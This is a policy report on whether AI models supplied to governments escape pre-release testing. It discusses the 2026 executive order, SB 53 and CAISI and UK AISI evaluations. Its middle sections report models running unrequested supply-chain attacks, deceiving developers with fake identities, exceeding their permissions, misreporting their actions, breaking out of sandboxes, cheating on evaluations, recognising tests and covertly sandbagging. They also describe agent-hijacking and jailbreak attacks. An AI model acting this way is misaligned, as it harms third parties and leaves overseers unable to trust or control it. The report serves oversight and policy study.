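# Should AI companies' work with government be exempt from pre-release model testing?

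## What pre-release testing is and how government work can escape it

Pre-release testing, also called pre-deployment evaluation, checks an AI model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before anyone outside the developer and its testers can use it. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time, such as the GPT models from OpenAI and the Claude models from Anthropic, both American companies. Developers do much of this testing themselves and also bring in outside evaluators. The United States and Britain each have a government institute, set up in 2023, that also tests models.

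Governments oversee AI companies and are also their customers. When Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon, it said that Claude was in use on classified networks in US defence and intelligence, and that it also builds a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. This double role raises the question of whether safety oversight weakens when a model that a company supplies to government, or builds with it, skips the testing that a public release would face. A "government-work exemption" is any rule, definition, waiver or omission that lets such a model skip that testing.

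The term has to be that wide because no US federal rule in force appears to explicitly exempt government collaborations from testing, and there is no general federal duty to test in the first place. The main federal text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409 of June 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme and gives no authority for mandatory licensing. A model for government can still miss tests that its public counterpart gets.

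### The path to release

Engineers first pretrain a frontier model on a very large body of data. They then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Once the model works well enough, the company's own staff start using it, for instance to write code or help with research on its successors. The company then gives a few early partners access before the general release.

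Tests can take place at any of these points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because the company disclosed much about its progress in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said that after internal evaluations it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had placed the model at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover weaknesses that nobody knew about in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. The framework requires stronger safeguards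 for such a model during development as well as before release.

One of those safeguards is the "blocking" alignment evaluation that OpenAI describes in its safety overview for Astra. It checks the model's behaviour before staff can work with it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also restricted who could use the model's strongest hacking tools, even as release approached.

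Testing this early matters because a model can do damage before it has any customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly attributes the company's tighter controls on training to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between the end of training and the use of an advanced model in research on its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

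"Pre-release" is therefore ambiguous. A company's engineers and selected partners can use a model every day while it still counts as unreleased. If a test only has to be complete by the day of public release, everyone who gets the model earlier may be using an untested one, and government often gets it earlier. Under the June order, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is itself one of the partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that broad release typically follows the partner phase.

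### What testers look for, and who they are

A test of dangerous capability measures what harm a model could do, either at someone's direction or on its own, such as breaking into a computer network or helping with a biological weapon. Testers often weaken or remove the model's safeguards first, since a refusal would hide the underlying ability. Axios reported that OpenAI's production safeguards were not in place during the Hugging Face incident for this kind of reason, as part of the testing procedure.

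To test the strength of safeguards, testers restore the model's protections and attack them, which is called red-teaming. The protections include the model's trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. An input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. OpenAI gives the example of working with the American and British institutes to red-team its safeguards against biological misuse.

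Testers also look for unauthorised behaviour, where the risk comes from the model rather than its user. They give the model tools and a task and watch whether it exceeds its permissions. These tests are hard to run safely because the model needs something realistic to act on. In one of the incidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a misconfigured cybersecurity test let Meta's Muse model reach the internet, and the model hacked another company. After three incidents of its own, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly paused its in-house evaluations too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such a pause protects third parties, but the developer knows less about the model while it lasts.

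Some of these test results apply to other versions and settings better than others. A model's capabilities depend mostly on its training, so capability results should hold roughly for close variants of the same model. Safeguard results apply only to the product and configuration tested, so they no longer hold if someone changes the refusals or filters. It is harder to say how far behaviour results apply, because behaviour depends on the tools, permissions and instructions the model has in a given setting. Good behaviour in a public chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave when it runs for hours on a military network.

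Developers run tests of all these kinds. Outside evaluators work at a developer's invitation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Irregular, a security start-up, was running the Meta test, and that METR, a Californian non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Signatories of a voluntary accord with the White House have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

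The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for the American government. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and the Commerce Department has renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements allow evaluation both before public release and after deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that the testing takes place in classified environments. According to the summary in The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, CAISI had completed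 more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and its testers may receive models with reduced safeguards.

Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), depends on goodwill for its access to American models. The Trump administration asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed itself in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed by Rozen in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

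An independent test is one run by a body that neither built the model nor wants to use it. A defence agency's own testing before it accepts delivery of a model is therefore not independent, however competent its engineers. It is better described as a substitute review, a check done in place of an independent test. Substitute reviews can be good, and an agency knows some of its own risks better than any outsider does. But an agency under pressure to field a system has a reason to interpret the results generously.

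### What a test is for

A test can inform the developer, who may then fix the model, add safeguards or hold it back. It can also inform government officials about a model that is about to reach the market or that they are about to use. And it can give someone the power to stop a release, though in most current AI testing only the developer has that power.

OpenAI slowed Astra under its own framework. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But each company made its decision about its own product and could decide otherwise.

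Government has much less power over releases. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework for testing hacking ability that the White House completed in August 2026 is voluntary. The Commerce Department says its agreements with developers cover evaluation and research, and does not mention a veto. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, goes a little further. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives no official the power to block a release. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

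Washington can still stop a model by other means. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline altogether, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House's stated complaint was that Anthropic had made its Mythos model available to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Export controls are a trade power, and the administration used them when customers already had the models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would forbid deployment unless the developer complies with a federal testing programme. That would be closer to a true gate, but the article mentions no pass mark. WPXI reported that Amodei has asked for more, including the power to block the training or deployment of models whose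 capabilities outrun their safeguards.

An exemption matters more as testing moves closer to being mandatory. When a test only provides information, skipping it means the developer misses a chance to find a fault and the agency knows less about the tool it is using. If Congress gave someone the power to halt a release, an exemption would also remove a barrier to release.

### Five ways out

Government work can escape testing, or the duties that surround it, by five routes.

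1. An express clause takes government activity out of a law by name. SB 53 leaves risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" out of the catastrophic risks that developers must assess.
2. A definition of "release" covers only the public. The legislative digest of SB 53 on CalMatters mentions an older California duty to publish information about training data, which applies when a system "is made publicly available to Californians". A system for one agency would not trigger it.
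3. A waiver lets a named official set a requirement aside in a particular case. Suppose an agency's rules demand an independent test before any model goes onto its network, and its director signs a memo excusing one model for one urgent operation.
4. A clause yields to a government contract. SB 53 gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.
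5. Silence. The June 2026 order tells officials to help agencies obtain powerful models for cyber defence, and it contains no requirement that anyone test the safeguards or behaviour of those models before the agencies use them.

None of these texts requires an independent test, so none of the real examples is an exemption from one. The training-data rule requires disclosure. SB 53 requires developers to write down how they use third-party assessors, but it does not require an outside test. The June order is only partly silent, because the models in question are "covered frontier models", and a model receives that label through a classified assessment of its cyber capabilities. The examples do show how an exemption could be drafted, since the same words in a mandatory testing law would exempt government work from the test.

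Some of these routes are also easier to notice than others. A waiver leaves a signature, at least in principle, and a legislature can debate an express clause before passing it. Narrow definitions and silences are much harder to notice and may be unintentional. The contract clause is also unusual because it lets an agency and its supplier decide, since they can write terms that create a conflict with the state law. The word "strictly" limits this power, because a contract that only omits testing would not seem to displace that law.

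### When an exemption makes a difference

Exempting government work from pre-release testing often makes very little difference. If a company tests a model for public release and then sells the identical model to a ministry, the ministry still benefits from those tests. Anthropic says that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons and energy research centre, is expanding its access to Claude to make AI tools available to more than 10,000 staff. If the laboratory is using the ordinary commercial model, an exemption would affect almost no testing except tests of how the model behaves in the laboratory's own systems.

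An agency that receives a model weeks before the public may receive it before the testers have finished. Early access can be justified, since a model that finds security flaws is most useful to defenders before attackers have it. But a rule that grants an agency access for testing can end up allowing it to use the model in its work. An agency that begins to rely on a model during testing will also be slower to give it up if the results are bad.

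Modification matters more, because the model in use is no longer the one that was tested. Claude Gov is the clearest example. Anthropic says that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that they underwent the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. The lower refusal rate isn't a defect in itself, since intelligence analysts need a model that will work with secret documents. There is no reason to assume that Anthropic's statement is false, but it is a developer's account of its own testing, and the announcement names no outside tester. Tests of the public Claude can't settle whether Claude Gov is safe either, because they measured a model with different refusals.

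Some models are never released to the public. Anthropic offers Claude Gov only to customers in classified environments, so a test required at public release would never apply to it. This group could grow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in late November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, although other accounts of the same announcement describe a delay to training. If developers start withholding their strongest models from the public while still supplying selected customers, a testing rule triggered by public release would miss the models that most need testing. Lawmakers can avoid this by choosing an earlier trigger. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to any third party for use, which on its face includes a government agency. It also requires large developers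 to report on the risks of models they use only in-house.

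## What pre-release testing of AI models has found and missed

How much a government loses by skipping a test depends on what the test would have found. In 2025 and 2026, outside testers found serious flaws in products from OpenAI and Anthropic, including some that the companies' own tests had missed.

### Flaws in the safeguards

ChatGPT Agent is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer and browse the web for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, and at first thought that OpenAI's design made both useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let a skilled attacker control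 the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI seems to have found these flaws after release, so the case isn't a clear success for pre-release testing, but it does show that the product reached the public with a serious fault. Another outside team, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial weaknesses, according to VentureBeat. CAISI's team included specialists in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and the attack needed both kinds of knowledge.

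UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that beat the whole system, and it set off so many alerts in the process that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

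OpenAI gave the institute models with certain guardrails removed, let it read the reasoning of the company's internal safety monitors, and turned off account bans. Real attackers don't get this access, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for them to find. A developer would be reckless to give strangers this kind of access, so few outsiders can test models this thoroughly.

Both institutes also attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks, before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several types of weakness. One of them, a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw. The testers found some weaknesses before deployment and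 others afterwards, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of each.

UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But safeguards vary widely in quality. For some kinds of harmful request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. An agency that takes a model with untested safeguards should expect them to have vulnerabilities, and it can't easily guess how serious those are.

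### A test that reversed the developer's ranking

Tests of unauthorised behaviour are newer. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, UK AISI tested whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people's systems depend on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the set-up. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. UK AISI also switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity.

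OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although the exercises did not ask for one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

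OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. UK AISI published its figure more than three weeks later, so the two may reflect different rounds of testing or different ways of counting. The card also reports that attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Clear instructions prevented most of this behaviour, but an agency that writes vague ones could see much more of it.

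OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was better behaved than Sol. In one, the company set very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target, which the models had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test system. Sol often attacked the easier target anyway, while Astra never did. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, also saw less misconduct from Astra in a simulated research task.

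| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Falsifying data labels in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

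These results can all be correct, because they describe different situations. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, while UK AISI based its test on cases of models attacking real open-source projects. UK AISI's result shows that Astra is not always the safer model at staying within bounds, although the first four rows alone suggest that it is. OpenAI might not have learned about this exception from the tests it had chosen.

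OpenAI released Astra despite the finding, relying on its safeguards and on monitoring of the model's actions. It published the finding in the system card the same day. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the result would matter more to an agency that wanted the model without some of those safeguards than to an ordinary customer.

### A test that stopped a release

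On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back, and in some tests described its actions inaccurately. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. However, the model was less inclined to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between that persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions.

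This is good evidence that testing can stop a release, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, so it is little evidence of whether an independent test would have had the same effect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The cancelled launch was for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. It is unclear from her remark what bar applies to a model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff or supplies to a few partners. A government-work exemption would matter a great deal if a developer could give an agency a model it had judged unfit for the public.

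### Why a good result can mislead

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore thought that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how far it acts as people intend. This makes the 0.17% in the table much less reassuring. Realistic test environments are also hard to build. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity.

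This awareness could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is grading it. In the supply-chain test, the model might have behaved badly because it thought nothing was real, and UK AISI regards this as the main limitation of its finding. But a model can also mistake something real for a simulation. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they took actions outside their task.

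Outside testers also get little time. Apollo had a near-final version of Astra for three days, and had high-volume access to a version with visible reasoning on only two of those days. UK AISI did not finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. These were voluntary tests of a prominent public release, which suggests that requiring an independent test would achieve little unless the rule also guaranteed enough time and access.

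Some tests have become too easy for the newest models. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it finished. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that the models' safeguards were off, no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Even so, when a model solves the hardest available test every time, testers can't tell how much more it can do.

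Longer tests help, but testers are short of time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. A tester who ended every run after one day would have missed more than half of its successes and might have reported the model as much weaker than it was. More generally, UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limits on computing power changes the capability that a test measures.

Biological tests have a related problem. OpenAI uses four to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and thinks two may now be too easy to be informative. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound, but Astra's actual level of knowledge could be anywhere between the two.

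An agent's final answer is also a poor guide to how it worked. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scoring that checks only for the right answer would count a cheat as a success. Asking the agent what it did isn't reliable either, as GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports show. Someone has to read the transcript, the full record of the agent's steps, which can be very long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. UK AISI has built software to help its staff decide which parts to read.

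Finally, a model could underperform on tests on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this covertly and concluded that OpenAI would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. It has not reported Astra doing this without being told to, but the result weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored low on capability tests.

### Harm before release

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were being tested or trained. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, OpenAI's experimental agents got round their restrictions and set up unauthorised channels to communicate. OpenAI says the incident centred on very difficult problems from an academic hacking benchmark.

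Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own cyber evaluations, partly because a misconfiguration had left a testing environment run by a third party connected to the open internet.

In a UK AISI exercise, agents also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and OpenAI attributes two of the 19 events to GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. It told them which networks they could attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had used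 no network sandbox. Since it had also disabled the cyber classifiers, he found the result entirely unsurprising.

Training is also risky. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during a training run. Mint reports that the monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The same month, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

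A test required only at public release would have come too late to prevent this kind of harm, and it would also come too late for an agency with early access. Besides its blocking alignment evaluation, OpenAI now restricts Astra models for an initial period before its staff can use them widely. It also monitors all work in which these models use tools, and the monitoring system can alert people who can stop the work.

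These incidents also complicate the case for more testing, because in several of them the test itself created the danger. UK AISI's test was independent and still put outsiders at risk. Safeguards are often off in such tests, so the rates of misconduct are little guide to how an ordinary product behaves with its protections on. The danger came from combining a capable model with tools and a network connection. An agency can create the same combination when it uses an unreleased model, so the useful time to test is before the agency connects the model to anything important.

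### How much an independent test adds

Independent testing seems to add a good deal to checks on safeguards. Outside testers kept finding flaws, and developers fixed faults that they might otherwise have found much later. The evidence that independent tests reveal problems in models' behaviour is weaker. UK AISI found something in Astra that the developer's tests had not suggested, but the finding relies on a simulation that the model may have recognised as one. There is even less evidence that independent tests change release decisions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and it already had UK AISI's result when it released GPT-6 Astra.

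Most of what is known about the 2025 work comes from two company posts published on the same day. Companies have a reason to publicise flaws they have already fixed, and the institutes have a reason to want their work to look useful. AISI and NIST both confirmed the collaborations but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI also says its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, which might have found some of the same faults. Neither company estimates in its post how many would have been found anyway. A proper comparison would give an internal and an outside team the same model, access and time, then count the serious flaws that only one of them found. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to think that an agency loses something by skipping an independent test, but nobody can say with much confidence how much.

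## The 2026 White House order: government as tester and first user

Executive Order 14409 gives the government roles as both a tester and an early user of frontier models, but it doesn't make testing a condition of use.

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. He signed a revised version on 2 June. According to BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, the revision cut the government's maximum early access to a model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The revision also routed NIST's role through the Commerce Secretary.

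### How the testing scheme works

Section 3 of the White House order gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies. The government can share its assessments with developers.

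The NSA defends government networks and spies on foreign ones, so it has an obvious use for a model that is good at hacking. This work probably makes it a very competent judge of such models. But it isn't an independent tester, because it may want to use the models it assesses.

The process also measures only cyber capabilities. A model could give dangerous help with biological weapons, or regularly exceed its permissions, and still fall below the threshold. A high score doesn't show whether the model's safeguards work.

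Under Section 3(b), developers who choose to take part can ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold. If it is, they can give the government early access and work with officials to select the trusted partners who get the model next. For example, a company that finishes such a model in March might give the government access on 1 April, give a few banks and power companies access on 1 May, and release the model to the public in June. The government would then have the model for 30 days before the partners did, which is the maximum. The company could also offer three days or none.

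The order doesn't limit what the government can do with the model during that time. It calls for protections such as confidentiality and cybersecurity, and for "use" requirements, but it doesn't specify which uses are acceptable. Officials could spend the month testing the model or using it to search their own networks for flaws. The order doesn't require them to report what they find, or require the company to fix a problem before release.

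Officials help select the partners, which gives them influence over who gets a powerful tool first. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

Section 3(c) is supposed to answer that fear, but it is narrower than a ban on licensing. It says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that section 3 also creates a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory scheme would need.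 Congress could attach a duty to that benchmark later, and several bills would make government access compulsory.

### What an agency must do before it uses a model

Section 2(c)(iii) deals with the government as a user. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. These tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

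A model is labelled "covered" because it is good at hacking, so the assessment that makes it eligible for this programme is evidence of danger rather than safety. Nobody has to test its safeguards or behaviour before an agency installs it. A pure capability benchmark could miss behaviour such as the supply-chain attacks that UK AISI saw from GPT-6 Astra.

The deadlines also show that testing was not a precondition. CISA's guidance on access was due within 30 days, by 2 July, while the process for identifying covered models was not due until 1 August. The words "where appropriate" allowed officials to wait, but the order did not require them to.

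Sections 2(a) and 2(b), which cover national security systems and the Pentagon's networks, direct officials to prioritise cyber defence through "appropriate and expeditious action". Neither mentions testing AI models. Agencies may still have to run tests under other rules, which the order leaves in place, and CISA could write a testing requirement into its guidance.

The order makes no test compulsory for a covered model, whether it goes to a government agency or a bank, so government gets no special exemption. But the government can get the model earlier, when fewer people have examined it, and the order encourages agencies to adopt it.

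CISA might also struggle to act as a careful gatekeeper. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reports that the agency has lost staff and programmes over the past two years and has had an acting director since February. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, to lead it. The article adds that the White House appears to be sidelining CISA in a key AI security initiative.

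### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the whole public lost access.

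Accounts differ on the reason for the suspension. The White House pointed to a Chinese-linked entity's access to Mythos, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the suspension of Fable to security fears. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor.

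Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that government testing had little influence. It reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that the centre's director was briefed on the model's capabilities. It describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to reopen access.

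OpenAI released GPT-5.6 next, on 26 June, as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said it made the change at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day.

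Critics on both left and right concluded that the scheme was no longer voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the order had created an involuntary approval regime. The Center for American Progress made a similar argument from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, adding that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, wrote that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks.

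This last claim goes slightly too far, because officials had not yet finished the framework and instead used export controls against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. The two cases are good evidence that companies find it hard to refuse the administration, but weaker evidence that the order itself amounts to a licensing system.

Officials delayed the public's access to GPT-5.6 by almost two weeks, but the order did not require agencies to wait for any test before using the model themselves. Export controls can't fill that gap, because they restrict foreign access and wouldn't by themselves stop an American agency from using the model.

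### The unpublished August framework

Officials then turned the order's outline into a detailed framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day, the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, although Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final. The administration had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

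Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. The order, by contrast, refers only to cyber capabilities and does not distinguish between open and closed models.

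Axios also reports several rules for the 30-day review:

- Only a limited number of employees would have access to a model.
- The government would keep models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.
- Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, instead of a single office.

If these details are right, the framework is more cautious than the order. An agency could hardly use a model for everyday work if only a few people could log in, in a secure facility, so the rules would reduce the risk that early access for testing turns into early operational use. But they might not apply after the 30 days, and Axios reports no rule requiring an agency to see satisfactory results before it adopts a model.

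Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the results more useful, since safeguards can change a lot during development. But testers may then find a serious flaw only weeks before launch, when the company has a strong incentive to go ahead.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. It reportedly states that nothing in it restricts these models once they are public. This is a large gap, but it isn't an exemption for government work, because it depends on how the developer distributes a model, not on who uses it. If a defence agency and a private hospital downloaded the same open model, both would be using a model outside the framework, whereas an exemption for government work would treat them differently.

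Companies with less advanced systems also seem likely to fall outside the framework, so an agency could buy a weaker closed model that had never gone through the government's process. This may be reasonable if the model has few dangerous capabilities, but the model could still leak sensitive information or make serious mistakes.

### The case for secrecy

The White House has not publicly explained why it is keeping the framework private. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside input. The order requires the cyber benchmark to be classified but doesn't require secrecy for the rest of the framework.

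There is still a reasonable case for some secrecy. A public benchmark could tell hostile governments which hacking techniques American officials worry about most. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Companies are also more likely to hand over an unreleased model if they trust officials to protect their trade secrets.

These arguments support hiding test questions and some results. They are much weaker as reasons to hide the rules of the process, such as how long officials can keep a model or whether an agency can use it before the review ends. The administration could publish those rules without revealing any test questions.

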